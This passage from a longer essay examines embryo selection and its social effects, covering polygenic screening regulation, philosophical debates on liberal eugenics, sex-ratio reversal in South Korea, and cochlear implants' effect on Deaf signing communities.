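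Most of the pressure on companies has so far come from professional and industry bodies, which cannot ban anything. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not use polygenic screening outside research. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal, and it was still selling the predictions in November.

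British law lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo and bans testing for any other. A clinic may test for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk of it, usually because the patients or their relatives carry a known genetic fault. Peter Thompson, who heads the fertility regulator, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that polygenic scores do not qualify. He adds that clinics may not use them to choose an embryo even if a foreign company did the analysis.

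This ban is hard to enforce. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reports that couples have sent their embryos' data to American companies. A patient can then ask for embryo number one without giving a reason. Cristina Hickman, the founder of a London clinic, doubts that a judge would make her transfer embryo number three instead. A reply to Thompson published by the same charity disputes his view that data protection law gives patients no right to the raw data.

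British law also forbids clinics from preferring an embryo with a known abnormality that carries a significant risk of a serious condition to an embryo without one, according to *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing* (Mincheva, 2026), a paper for the regulator's scientific committee. So Britain allows less selection than the United States, but is less neutral about the selection it allows.

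### The liberal defence

The eugenics movements of the early twentieth century wanted the state to control who had children. Governments sterilised people they considered defective, restricted immigration and banned marriages between races, while other programmes encouraged "fitter" families to have more children. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (Houtz and Mueller, 2025) notes that many of the traits these movements targeted, such as deafness and intellectual disability, are now called disabilities.

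The philosopher Nicholas Agar made the contrast with this history central to his defence of selection, first in a 1998 article and then in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). The old eugenicists had one idea of a good human being and imposed it on everyone. Under liberal eugenics, the state takes no view on which traits are best, and parents follow their own values. Agar expected parents' choices to differ because people disagree about what makes a good life. He also argued that if parents may use lessons to try to make a child more musical, they may use genetic means too, unless there is a special reason against it. In either case, parents may not narrow the child's future choices to suit their own plans.

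Julian Savulescu went further in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), which argues that parents have a moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life. Suppose a couple have two embryos, and the only known difference is that one has a predisposition to asthma. Savulescu thinks they should choose the other, and he applies the same reasoning to traits that are not diseases, such as intelligence. He says other reasons can outweigh this duty, and that the state may try to persuade parents but not force them. He accepts that selection might increase inequality but thinks it should sometimes be allowed anyway.

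Philip Kitcher is often grouped with these defenders, but *The Lives to Come* (1996) is more guarded. Kitcher argued that some form of eugenics is unavoidable once people can learn about the genes of a future child, because even leaving every decision to parents affects who is born, so he asked what form it should take. He compared eugenic practices on four features: how coercive they are, whose reproduction they target, which traits they select, and whether their science is sound. A policy that involves little coercion can therefore still do badly on the other three.

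Kitcher's ideal combined free choice with good public information, respect for difference and proper support for disabled people. He warned that without the other three, laissez-faire eugenics might still push the population in one direction to satisfy social prejudice rather than to prevent suffering. The American market has the free choice he wanted but, judging by the watchdog's ruling on Nucleus, does not yet have reliable information.

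### Pressure through the back door

The sociologist Troy Duster had made a similar warning central to *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990), the book that gave Thomas and Rothman the title of their critique of Down syndrome screening. He thought eugenics could return through screening and treatment programmes, each introduced for the sake of health, and did not expect governments to bring back compulsory sterilisation. Parents would decide for themselves, but knowing what care costs, what insurers cover and what other people think of a child whose birth could have been avoided.

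The history gives this some support. Houtz and Mueller describe how eugenicists after the Second World War turned from state control to private decisions. Sheldon Reed, who coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947, described it as "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations". He wanted to help families and also expected information about risk to lead to fewer disabled children. From the start, advocates of prenatal testing commonly argued that it would save the state money.

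A liberal can reply that pressure is not coercion, and that the right response to pressure is to relieve it. If parents select against a disability because they cannot afford the care, the government should pay for the care. Taking away the test would leave them with the same bills and fewer options. Parents might also make the same choice without any pressure. Nearly everyone would want to spare a child Tay-Sachs disease, and that agreement does not make the choice suspect.

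This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban testing, but making it means conceding Duster's main point. Whether the choices are acceptable depends on conditions that parents do not control. Companies can start selling tests long before governments improve those conditions, and Munday and Savulescu themselves warn that without regulation "the market effectively decides ethical issues".

### The child's relation to the parents

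The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that people can regard each other as equals partly because no one designed anyone else. A teenager can reject the piano lessons and religious instruction her parents gave her, but she cannot reject their decision about her genes in the same way. She may feel that she is not the sole author of her life, and she can never take the role of designer toward her parents. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

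His argument fits genetic engineering better than selection. Nobody chooses their own genes, and genes inherited by chance are just as permanent as selected ones. A girl whose parents selected her embryo cannot complain that they altered her, because without that choice a different child would have been born. Her parents also hardly designed her if selection added only a few IQ points.

Parents' expectations could harm a child even where the genetic prediction is weak. James Tabery, a bioethicist interviewed by NPR, imagines parents saying "We paid for you to be smart" to a child who struggles at school. Ishii worries that parents could trust the score so much that they neglect the teaching and encouragement the child needs. Nobody has yet studied families with selected children long enough to say how common such behaviour is. Because the harm would come from what parents believe about the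 test, exaggerated advertising makes it more likely.

Michael Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2007) is about the attitude behind choosing a child's traits. Sandel thinks parents should appreciate children as gifts and accept that much about them is beyond anyone's control. The drive to control these traits, he thinks, damages the parents' relationship with the child even if the child is not harmed. As more traits become a matter of choice, people will also hold parents responsible for them, and others may blame a couple who have a child with Down syndrome. People who no longer see their talents as luck may also feel less obliged to share the rewards with those who are less talented.

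Sandel accepts Agar's comparison with upbringing. He agrees that selecting a clever embryo resembles drilling a toddler for nursery-school interviews, and he thinks both are bad. The more serious difficulty is that his argument seems to count against medicine too, since treating disease also means refusing to accept what nature gives. Sandel answers that healing a sick child restores natural capacities and so respects the gift, but selecting against disease heals no one, so it is unclear whether his argument permits it. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that a parent may want to control a child's traits only for the child's good, with no desire for mastery as such. The Wards, who want a child without diabetes, seem to fit her description.

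Sandel's prediction about blame does not depend on his view of children as gifts, and it is more relevant to how choices spread. If parents who decline a test are blamed for the result, each couple that accepts the test makes it slightly harder for the next couple to refuse. Acceptance would then reinforce itself without anyone ordering couples to test.

### Whose idea of the best child

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, criticized the duty to have the best child. In *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), he pointed out that how well a person's life goes depends on the society they live in. In a racist society, a child with lighter skin can expect an easier life, so a parent who follows Savulescu's principle has a reason to choose lighter skin. The same principle gives parents a reason to select against any trait that attracts prejudice. And if there is a best child for a given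 society, parents who reason correctly will all look for roughly the same one, so the variety that Agar expected would disappear even though every parent was free to choose.

This example is no longer far-fetched. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review, lists skin tone among the complex traits for which polygenic screening can estimate a genetic likelihood.

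Savulescu can answer that parents must weigh the duty against other reasons, such as not collaborating with injustice, and that a society should fight racism directly. But a parent cannot end racism before the embryo transfer, while the benefit to the child is immediate. The reply works better for laws than for private choices, since a government can ban clinics from selling a skin-tone score.

In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow raised a different problem, about gene editing. If enhancement improves every year, parents who buy the best available version will have a child who is soon out of date, and employers and universities would prefer people born later. Polygenic scores have improved in roughly this way. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern estimated that using the best score of 2016 to select among ten embryos could gain about 3 IQ points, less than half of what Nucleus claims for 2026.

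However, a child selected in 2016 has lost nothing in absolute terms, and three or four points are small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Older workers already compete with younger ones who had better schooling. Sparrow's worry would become serious if each generation of the technology brought large gains, but selecting among a handful of embryos cannot produce them.

The legal scholar Dov Fox used liberal premises to argue against liberal eugenics. *The Illiberality of 'Liberal Eugenics'* (2007) begins with John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things such as income and liberty that people want whatever their other plans. Fox added "natural" primary goods, meaning inherited capacities that are useful in almost any life, such as resistance to disease and general mental ability. Liberal states require schooling and some medical care, whatever parents prefer, because a child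 needs these to become an independent adult. If selection could safely and effectively provide the same kind of benefit, the reasons for compulsory schooling would also support compulsory selection. Fox concluded that liberal eugenics is self-refuting, because it starts from parents' freedom but ends up justifying state eugenics.

Liberals can reply that compulsory selection would impose IVF on women, whereas compulsory schooling requires no surgery on the mother. Schooling also benefits a child who already exists, while parents who decline selection deprive no particular child. These replies answer the case for compulsion but not the milder part of Fox's argument. A state that considers some traits useful in every life is no longer neutral about traits, and it would have a reason to subsidise or recommend selection. Danish screening shows that a free offer from a trusted health service can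 have a large effect.

### A race that leaves everyone where they started

Parents can converge because they are competing, as well as because they share a standard, as in Sparrow's account. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) report that Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has said people would be interested in a test that gave their child "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". MIT has a limited number of places, so this benefit is positional, meaning its value to one family depends on what other families have.

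Suppose many families have one child each, and a university admits the top tenth by test score. A place is worth $1 million to a family over the child's life. Selection costs $50,000 and, taking the Nucleus estimate at face value, adds about 7 points to the child's expected score. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, if only one family selects, its child's chance of a place rises from 10% to about 20%. If every other family selects, the child of the one that doesn't has about a 4% chance. The table shows the chance of a place, followed by the average value to the family minus any selection cost.

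| | No other family selects | Every other family selects |
|---|---|---|
| This family does not select | 10%, worth $100,000 | 4%, worth $40,000 |
| This family selects | 20%, worth $150,000 | 10%, worth $50,000 |

Each family is better off selecting, whatever the others do. But when they all select, each child has the same 10% chance as before and each family has spent $50,000. They would all prefer that nobody selected, but no family can bring that about by abstaining. Kahn's railway passengers at least saved money by taking the car, whereas these families spend money and gain no advantage.

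The same arithmetic explains Hsu's pitch. If a university admits only the top 1%, a family that alone gained 7 points would raise its child's chance of admission to almost 3%. An early customer could therefore get a threefold advantage, but not every customer could.

The race depends on the size of the gain and the price of selection. With the more realistic gain of 4.5 points, a family that selects alone still comes out slightly ahead, at about $110,000. But once everyone else selects, a family does better to save the $50,000 and accept a 6% chance, so some families would select and others would not. A cheaper test or a better score would restart the race, and companies are working on both.

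The example also covers only university places. Intelligence has other uses, and a more intelligent population might cure more diseases or run better governments. Good health is hardly positional, since a child who avoids diabetes benefits just as much if her classmates avoid it too. So the race is an objection to selecting for height or exam success, but a poor one to what most of NPR's interviewees wanted. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that the companies themselves press parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life. If so, advertising could lead families who would otherwise have cared only about health to join the race.

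### Whether free choices can converge as tightly as a command

Duster's and Sparrow's arguments, and the argument about a competitive race, all rely on the claim that people who are free to choose differently may, under shared pressures, choose as uniformly as if they had been ordered to. This has already partly happened with Down syndrome. Nearly all Danish women who received a prenatal diagnosis ended the pregnancy, though no law required it.

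However, selecting for the same trait does not always make people alike. Suppose every couple in a country used IVF, had ten embryos and transferred the one with the highest score for intelligence. The Nucleus figures imply that, ignoring failed transfers, average IQ would rise by about 7 points, but the standard deviation would fall only from 15 to about 14.5. The children would be nearly as varied as before because each couple would be choosing among their own embryos and the score misses most of what makes people differ. The results would be the same if couples were required to do this.

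The effect on Down syndrome is much greater because the condition is either present or absent, and parents can find out which. Polygenic selection shifts a trait's average without removing a recognisable group. It could come closer to removing one if companies could reliably select against a trait that people regard as a category, as they do with dwarfism or deafness.

Embryo selection is currently too rare to change even the population average much. One in 25 Australian births in 2018 followed IVF, according to Munday and Savulescu, and only a small fraction of IVF couples anywhere buy polygenic scores. Some people now go through IVF just to screen their embryos, but most will not as long as the procedure is expensive and physically hard.

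Behaviour that converges by choice also depends more on circumstances than behaviour that is commanded. Some Danish couples knowingly continued a pregnancy after a diagnosis, and no one punished them. Far fewer women had screening in the Netherlands, where it was neither free nor routine, than in Denmark. An enforced order would have produced much the same behaviour in both countries. Free choices can be just as uniform, but a change in price, information or support may make them less so. Such changes are also the best available test of whether parents are responding to pressure. If uptake falls sharply when the pressure is relieved, the earlier agreement did not simply reflect what parents wanted.

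The way companies rank embryos also weakens Agar's contrast between one central plan and many private values. Few parents can weigh a dozen risk scores against each other, so many will probably take the embryo ranked first, which depends on how the company weights each risk in its index. If two or three companies came to dominate the market, their weights would shape the choices of thousands of families, much as the Danish cut-off did, except that no ministry would have to publish or defend them. A regulator that wanted to protect parents' freedom could require companies to disclose the weights and to show each risk separately before offering an overall ranking.

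## Sex selection in South Korea and its reversal

In 1990, South Korean women gave birth to 116.5 boys for every 100 girls. Without selection the ratio is about 105, and because boys are slightly more likely to die young, the sexes are about equal in number by the age when people have children. By 2013 the Korean ratio had fallen to 105.3. Births of children with Down syndrome have not recovered in any country that screens widely, so South Korea is the best case for studying what can reverse the effect of many private choices.

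### How the ratio rose

*Old Habits Die Hard?* (Yoo, Hayford and Agadjanian, 2016) adopts the demographer Christophe Guilmoto's three conditions for a skewed sex ratio. Parents must want a son strongly enough to act on it, want few children, and be able to learn the sex before birth.

Korean parents wanted sons because land, the family name and the duty to support ageing parents passed down the male line. Das Gupta (2021) notes in *Son preference and “missing girls” in Asia* that many pre-industrial societies favoured sons, but most left a daughter some way to help her own parents, such as inheriting if she had no brothers. Parents select against girls only where a daughter has to marry and support her husband's parents rather than her own.

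Smaller families made the preference for sons harder to satisfy. Korean women had about six children each in the early 1960s and about two by the early 1980s. If each birth has a 48.8% chance of being a girl, a couple with six children has a 1% chance of having no son, and a couple with two has a 24% chance. At first, couples without a son kept having children. That makes the last-born child more likely to be a boy, but it doesn't change the sex ratio among all births, because the odds are the same in every pregnancy. When tests for fetal sex became available in the early 1980s, couples could abort a female fetus and try again.

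Japanese parents also favoured sons, but the country's sex ratio at birth stayed normal. Yoo and colleagues think this is because Japanese families were already small when the tests arrived. Das Gupta puts Japan among the countries where daughters could help their parents, so the preference for sons may also have been weaker there.

The Korean government wanted couples to have fewer children but did not intend to reduce the share of girls. Abortion had been illegal since the 1950s, but officials rarely enforced the law because they were promoting family planning. One slogan of the family planning campaign was "Daughter or son, stop at two and bring them up well", and the advertising showed a father happy with two daughters. Parents who agreed to stop at two children but still wanted a son had a stronger reason to use sex-selective abortion.

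### Counting the missing girls

To turn a ratio into a number of girls, we need the number of births. The Asia Business Daily's *Total Fertility Rate Hits 0.8 in 2025, Rebounding for Second Year* puts each year's cohort in the 600,000s in the late 1980s and in the 700,000s in the early to mid-1990s, so 650,000 is a reasonable figure for 1990. Then

boys = 650,000 × 116.5 / 216.5 ≈ 349,800

girls = 650,000 − 349,800 ≈ 300,200

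expected girls = 349,800 / 1.05 ≈ 333,100

and about 33,000 girls are missing, or one in ten.

This method takes the number of boys as given, so it roughly counts the pregnancies that parents ended because the fetus was a girl. It overstates how many more girls would have been born without the tests, because some couples who ended such a pregnancy and then had a boy would otherwise have had the girl and stopped having children. If there would have been 650,000 births with or without the tests, about 317,100 of them would have been girls, and the shortfall is only about 17,000.

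Even by the higher figure, the reduction rate in South Korea's worst year was 10%, compared with 54% for Down syndrome in Canada in 2020. Most Korean parents who practised sex selection wanted to be sure of a son, and many were content to have daughters as well. Parents who end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome generally want no child with the condition, so their choices can bring the number of such births much closer to zero.

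### Whether the ban worked

In 1987 the government banned medical staff from finding out the sex of a fetus and telling the family. The sex ratio at birth peaked three years later.

Doctors found ways around the ban on revealing a fetus's sex. *Why are Koreans not told their baby's sex?* (Jin, 2024) reports that they hinted at it by telling a woman to buy pink shoes or saying that the baby looked like its mother. A lawyer who challenged the ban said the police hardly ever investigated. However, an obstetrician who helped bring an earlier challenge had been suspended from practice after telling parents the sex. In that case, *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008), the Constitutional Court of Korea accepted the aim of preventing sex-selective abortion but ruled that a ban covering the whole of pregnancy went too far. Parliament then allowed disclosure after 32 weeks.

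The sex ratio of last-born children is better evidence than patchy enforcement that the ban did not cause the reversal. If the ban had worked while parents still badly wanted sons, they would have gone back to having children until they had a boy, and last-born children would still have been mostly boys. Yoo and colleagues tracked this ratio in national surveys of married women aged 15 to 44.

| | 1991 | 2012 |
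|---|---|---|
| Boys per 100 girls among last-born children | 159.2 | 107.1 |
| Women with two daughters who wanted or were considering another child | 29.7% | 5.6% |
| Women with two sons who wanted or were considering another child | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Women who said a son was necessary or better to have | 69.2% | 40.5% |

A ban on disclosure cannot explain why parents gave up the old method as well as the new one. The cost of raising children may be part of the reason, since a couple may still want a son, but not enough to pay for a third child. The last row suggests that many women still felt this way in 2012.

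The Constitutional Court struck down the rest of the ban in February 2024 by six votes to three. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules Medical Law Unconstitutional for Prohibiting Fetal Gender Disclosure*, the majority held that withholding the sex was not an appropriate way to protect fetal life. The dissenters also thought the rule restricted parents too much, but they wanted parliament to replace it with an earlier cut-off. The Asia Business Daily's *Pink?* reports that parliament deleted the rule that December with no votes against. The sex ratio at birth had been 104.7 in 2022, when early disclosure was still illegal. If it stays near that level now that doctors can disclose the sex at any stage, it will be hard to argue that the ban was keeping it low.

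### Why parents stopped needing a son

Son preference in South Korea was already weakening while the sex ratio at birth was still rising, so anyone judging from birth figures alone in the 1980s would have thought the preference was growing stronger. Chung and Das Gupta (2007), in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*, explain that better technology made it easier for parents who still wanted sons to have them, and that this outweighed the decline in preference until the mid-1990s. The share of women who said they "must have a son" fell from 47.7% in 1985 to 5.7% in 2015.

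Chung and Das Gupta estimated that rising education and urbanization together explained 27% of the fall in son preference between 1991 and 2003. Educated women were less likely to insist on a son, and the share of women going to college rose from 22.5% in 1980 to 65.4% in 2000. But the preference also fell among women with the same education living in the same kind of place, so Chung and Das Gupta attributed the other 73% to changing social norms.

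The 73% is what remained after accounting for the causes that could be measured. It could include a real change in norms, in which each family that is content with daughters makes it easier for the next family to be content with them too. It could also include anything else that affected the whole country in those years, such as pensions, new laws or advertising campaigns.

Women's paid work explains less of the change. The share of women in the labour force stayed around 50% for two decades while the sex ratio fell, and many women left their jobs when they had children. But women's pay rose relative to men's, and one study that Yoo and colleagues cite found that this contributed to the fall.

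Family law became more equal, but some of the most important changes came late. Under the *hoju* system, every family had a legal head, normally a man, and the eldest son was first in line to succeed him. Parliament weakened the system in 1990 and abolished it in 2005, after the ratio had been falling for well over a decade. The 1990 reform fits the timing of the decline better. Das Gupta thinks equality laws and media campaigns have had some effect, whereas evidence that bans work is limited.

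Das Gupta's explanation, based on support in old age, seems the most convincing because it also explains why parents began to prefer daughters rather than just becoming indifferent to a child's sex. When sons inherited the farm, parents depended on them for food and money. From the late 1970s, health insurance and pensions began to replace that support, and wages let people save for themselves. Couples in city apartments lived further from the husband's relatives, and a daughter could live near her parents as easily as a son could. As parents lived longer, they needed company and physical care more than money, and they came to expect these from daughters.

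South Koreans' preference for sons has reversed. In 1992, 58% preferred sons and 10% preferred daughters, according to The Korea Times' *Why Koreans increasingly prefer daughters over sons* (2026). In a 2024 Gallup International survey, 28% preferred daughters, the highest share among the 44 countries surveyed, and 15% preferred sons. In an April 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 62% said a family should have at least one daughter, and 35% said it should have at least one son. Among people aged 70 and over, who are closest to needing care, 73% thought it was important to have a daughter.

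If parents want daughters because they expect women to do the caring, the reversal is not simply a victory for equality. *Correlates of Contemporary Gender Preference for Children in South Korea* notes that researchers have proposed this explanation without testing it directly. Some parents also still want sons. Korea JoongAng Daily's *I decided my child's sex over the phone* (2025) describes a woman who went abroad for IVF and had a male embryo transferred.

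### China, India and the world total

China's sex ratio at birth fell from 117.8 boys per 100 girls in 2006 to 109.8 in 2024, and India's fell from 109.6 in 2010 to 106.8, according to The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025). The magazine estimates that 1.6 million girls were missing from the world's births in 2000 and about 200,000 in 2025.

The second figure, The Economist's total for the whole world, looks low. China had about 9.5 million births in 2024, and its ratio of 109.8 implies about 208,000 missing girls there alone if the normal ratio is 105. The Economist may have assumed a higher normal ratio, which would greatly reduce the estimate where actual ratios are close to normal. Estimates for India also disagree. A national survey from 2019–2021 put the ratio at 108, according to Pew Research Center. With about 23 million births a year, each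 point on the ratio represents roughly 100,000 girls, so the survey implies roughly 300,000 missing girls a year. *Probabilistic projection of the sex ratio at birth and missing female births* projected 469,000 a year in India between 2017 and 2025, more than twice The Economist's world total. The true world total could plausibly be several hundred thousand a year. The BMJ describes a projection of 4.7 million more missing girls by 2030, and of 22 million by 2100 if selection spreads to countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan.

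China's 2000 census implied a shortfall of 12.8 million girls among people born since 1980, but *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China* reports that about 4.3 million of them were alive and unreported. Parents had a reason to hide a daughter because the state limited how many children they could have. That limit also makes China a poor example of uncoordinated choice, since it required many parents to have small families, which the South Korean government only encouraged.

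### What scarcity did to women's standing

South Korea's reversal came too early to be a response to an existing shortage of wives. A scarcity of women might create correcting feedback, in which men and their families treat women better and parents start wanting daughters again. In South Korea, a girl born in 1990 was only 17 in 2007, when the sex ratio at birth had already returned to roughly normal, so son preference collapsed before most of the missing girls would have been old enough to marry. Parents could have foreseen that their sons would struggle to find wives, but the research on the reversal gives much more weight to changes in old age and family life.

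The shortage of women came later. By 2021 South Korea had 19.6% more unmarried men than unmarried women, according to *19.6% More Unmarried Men than Women in Korea as of 2021* (2024), a release from the government research institute KIHASA. Part of this gap would exist without sex selection because men marry later than women. But the gap was more than 30% in North and South Gyeongsang, where births had been most skewed in the 1980s and 1990s, although young women leaving for Seoul may have widened the gap there.

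Some evidence suggests that scarcity gives women more bargaining power. In *How Do Sex Ratios Affect Marriage and Labor Markets?* (2002), the economist Joshua Angrist studied the children of immigrants to the United States, whose communities had very different ratios of men to women. Where men were more plentiful, women were more likely to marry and less likely to have a job, and couples with young children had higher incomes. Angrist thought this pattern was consistent with women having more bargaining power, since a woman with more choice of husband can hold out for a better one. But a wife without her own income may find it harder to leave, so women who gain bargaining power before marriage could lose some of it afterwards.

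A shortage of women can also make them targets of trafficking and violence. For *Give Us a Baby and We'll Let You Go* (2019), Human Rights Watch interviewed 37 survivors of trafficking from northern Myanmar, where traffickers promised women and girls jobs in China and sold them to Chinese families as brides. The Economist cites a study of six Asian countries that found skewed sex ratios led to more rape in all of them, and other studies that link the imbalance to violent crime in China. The effect of the ratio is hard to separate from the effect of the attitudes behind it, because places where parents reject daughters may be more dangerous for women anyway.

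Men can also look for wives abroad. *South Korea's preference for sons*, a demographer's article in the South China Morning Post, estimates that some 800,000 South Korean men may be unable to marry local women, and says the government supports the immigration of foreign brides. This relieves the shortage but also reduces the leverage that Korean women might have gained from it.

Korean women gained standing during the decades of sex selection. Parliament passed an equal employment law in 1987, introduced quotas for women in politics in 2000, and reformed family law. These gains can be explained without a scarcity of women, because women were still about half of the population, could vote, and were quickly becoming better educated. Mothers also helped decide to select against girls, often under pressure from relatives, so having women among the people choosing did not protect women as a group.

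### Why the law treats sex and disability differently

For years, South Korea allowed laboratories to test a pregnant woman's blood for Down syndrome from about ten weeks and report the result, but prohibited even her doctor from learning the fetus's sex from the same sample. Many other countries restrict selection by sex while offering tests for disability, often at public expense.

Burgess and Williams-Jones, in *Law in Tension with Evolving Ethical Perception*, ask whether this difference is defensible. They first set aside the moral status of the fetus. If a fetus has the same rights as a child, ending its life is wrong for either reason. If it doesn't, the case for treating the two reasons differently has to rest on the interests of other people or of the future child.

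Allen Buchanan and his co-authors argue that a balanced sex ratio is a public good. Burgess and Williams-Jones doubt that Western societies need a ratio close to one to one. Asia's experience makes Buchanan's argument look stronger than they allow, because other people's choices there have harmed men who cannot find partners and women whom traffickers sell to them. A fall in Down syndrome births does not harm outsiders in this way, although it may harm people who have the condition. But the public-good argument supports a ban only where most parents want the same sex. It gives no reason to stop a couple with three sons from choosing a daughter in a country where preferences balance out.

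Another common argument is that being female is not a disease, and any disadvantage it brings comes from society. By contrast, Lesch-Nyhan syndrome causes compulsive self-injury and is usually fatal, and no social reform would make it tolerable. Burgess and Williams-Jones place Down syndrome between these two cases.

If parents may select to spare a child hardship caused by society, then parents in a country that oppresses women have a reason to select against girls. Burgess and Williams-Jones give the example of Afghanistan under the Taliban. They conclude that a state may ban sex selection once it has made a serious and largely successful effort to end discrimination against women, because parents then have no good reason to fear for a daughter. They think no society has yet made a comparable effort for people with Down syndrome, so parents' fears are reasonable and the test for it should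 remain available.

This standard is coherent, but it permits a ban only when it is least needed. When South Korea introduced its ban in 1987, daughters still faced serious disadvantages and many parents wanted to select their children's sex. By 2024 a ban would have been much easier to justify, but hardly anyone was selecting.

Burgess and Williams-Jones recognise that many separate decisions can harm disabled people even though nobody intends it. They worry that disabled people may lose support, and that others may expect parents who declined a termination to bear the costs themselves. Even so, they reject restricting tests as a way to keep up political pressure. They argue that the same logic would imply that people should not do too much for a disabled relative, because visible hardship makes a better case for reform. As evidence against the loss-of-support argument, they cite Greece,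 where more resources became available for people with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, when testing reduced the number born with it.

Treating sex selection and selection against disability alike could mean lifting restrictions on sex selection, as Julian Savulescu has argued, or limiting tests for disability. South Korea's experience suggests that either change might matter less than parents' reasons for choosing. Pensions there removed most of the need for a son. Better services could also weaken parents' reasons for selecting against Down syndrome, but probably less completely, because services cannot remove the condition's medical effects.

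Under Burgess and Williams-Jones's standard, the law should change as society does, so selecting against some conditions could go from permitted to forbidden. They think deafness is already closer to sex than to Down syndrome, partly because of what Deaf people have achieved politically. A state could therefore bar hearing parents from selecting against a deaf child, but it would also have to bar Deaf parents from selecting against a hearing one.

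## Cochlear implants and the size of the signing Deaf community

The signing Deaf community can shrink without anyone selecting against deafness, because deaf children can be born in the usual numbers and grow up without learning to sign. Writers often use "Deaf" for people who share a sign language and its culture, and "deaf" for anyone with a serious hearing loss. Parents, doctors and schools largely decide whether a deaf child becomes Deaf.

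Most of these parents can hear. In the United States, 96% of deaf children are born into hearing families, according to *Taboo topics in deaf communities*. Sign languages therefore rarely pass from parent to child. Johnston and Schembri estimate in *Issues in the Creation of a Digital Archive of a Signed Language* that no more than 5–10% of deaf signers in Australia learned Auslan, the country's main sign language, from deaf parents. The others learned it from deaf people outside the family, often at a school for deaf children or, later, at a Deaf club.

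### From implant to language

A cochlear implant has an outer part that turns sound into electrical signals and electrodes that a surgeon threads into the inner ear. The electrodes stimulate the hearing nerve directly, bypassing damaged cells. Children with implants don't hear normally and are still deaf when the device is off, but many who get one early learn to understand speech and to talk. *Understanding the access and inclusion experiences of deaf people who use Auslan* (Hodge, 2024) reports that an Australian survey of 247 parents and 151 teachers found worse results in children who had other disabilities or got the implant after the age of two. Parents therefore have to decide before the child can have a say.

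An implant does not prevent a child from signing. About a third of the implanted children in that study used some signs, and the researchers did not find that signing predicted worse results. Children stop signing mainly because of the advice and schooling that tend to follow the operation. *Assessing the Vitality of New Zealand Sign Language* (McKee, 2017) reports that professionals commonly advised parents to give up signing after surgery. More than 90% of deaf children in New Zealand were individually enrolled in ordinary schools. McKee interviewed ten members of a deaf youth group. Six had signed as small children and stopped after getting an implant and starting school, and one of them said, "I just started forgetting it."

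Sign languages have survived much harsher treatment. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan declared speech the better way to teach deaf children, and schools across Europe banned signing from their classrooms, as van Steenwyk recounts in *Going, going, but not gone*. But those schools kept deaf children together, so they could go on signing outside class, and they did. A deaf child in an ordinary school today may have nobody to sign with, even if signing is allowed.

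### Johnston's forecast

In *W(h)ither the deaf community?* (2004, republished 2006), the linguist Trevor Johnston, who compiled the first Auslan dictionary, examined the future of Australia's signing Deaf community. He used enrolments in schools for deaf children, the 2001 census and newborn hearing test results, and found that severe childhood deafness was rarer than commonly assumed. According to ORIMA Research's *Report on supply and demand for Auslan interpreters*, his method gave an estimate of 6,434 deaf signers in 2001, or 0.034% of Australians. Earlier estimates had ranged from 7,000 to 15,400.

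Johnston thought the number of deaf signers had peaked in the early 1980s and begun to fall in the mid-1990s. He expected genetic screening and vaccination against rubella, which can deafen a fetus, to reduce the number of deaf children. He also expected implants and ordinary schooling to reduce the share of deaf children who learned to sign. There would then be too few new signers to replace those who died. Van Steenwyk summarises the forecast as possible extinction within "half a lifetime".

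If its members live for about 80 years, a community of 6,500 must gain about 80 deaf signers a year to keep its size. Newborn screening identifies about 300 Australian children a year with some degree of deafness, according to *Deaf role-models for Deaf children in hearing families*, so just over a quarter of them would have to become signers. The third of implanted children who used signs may not be enough, because some of them used Signed English, which puts signs in English word order, and a child who signs with a teacher may never join the Deaf community. Many of the 300 also hear well enough with hearing aids that their families never consider signing.

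In *Comments on 'W(h)ither the deaf community?'*, Hyde (2006) accepted that fewer deaf children were being born but doubted that the decline would be as fast or as damaging as Johnston feared. Johnston's starting figure may also have been too low. *Access and communication for deaf individuals in Australian primary care* points out that it left out deaf people who learned Auslan later in life. These late learners matter more as fewer children learn to sign at school.

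### What has happened since

Census figures seem at first to contradict Johnston. The number of people who reported using Auslan at home rose from 5,306 in 2001 to 16,242 in 2021, according to Deaf Connect's *Auslan User Statistics*. The 2021 form was the first to name Auslan as an example, which probably raised the count, but the number had also risen in every earlier census.

However, the census also counts hearing people, such as the children of Deaf adults. Auslan Signbank's *The deaf community* estimates that including hearing users would more than double the figure of 6,500. If more than half of the people in the 2021 count could hear, it included at most about 8,100 deaf signers, perhaps no more than in 2001. The 2001 census also seems to have counted many hearing children, since about a quarter of the people it recorded were under 16, whereas Johnston and Schembri described deaf signers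 as mostly over 40.

Before the August 2026 census, Deaf Australia, the national advocacy organisation, urged Auslan users to record their language and hoped for a total of 20,000 or even 30,000. A total that high would show that Auslan is popular, but not how many of its users are deaf. Half a lifetime has not yet passed since 2004 either, so Johnston's forecast about deaf signers remains untested. But anyone who took the forecast to mean that fewer Australians would soon use Auslan was wrong.

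New Zealand's figures are more informative because McKee could break them down by age. The number of people who said they could hold a conversation in New Zealand Sign Language fell from 27,285 in 2001 to 20,235 in 2013. It fell 44% among children under 15 but only 6% among people over 64. The total had partly recovered to about 24,700 by 2023, but this count also includes hearing people.

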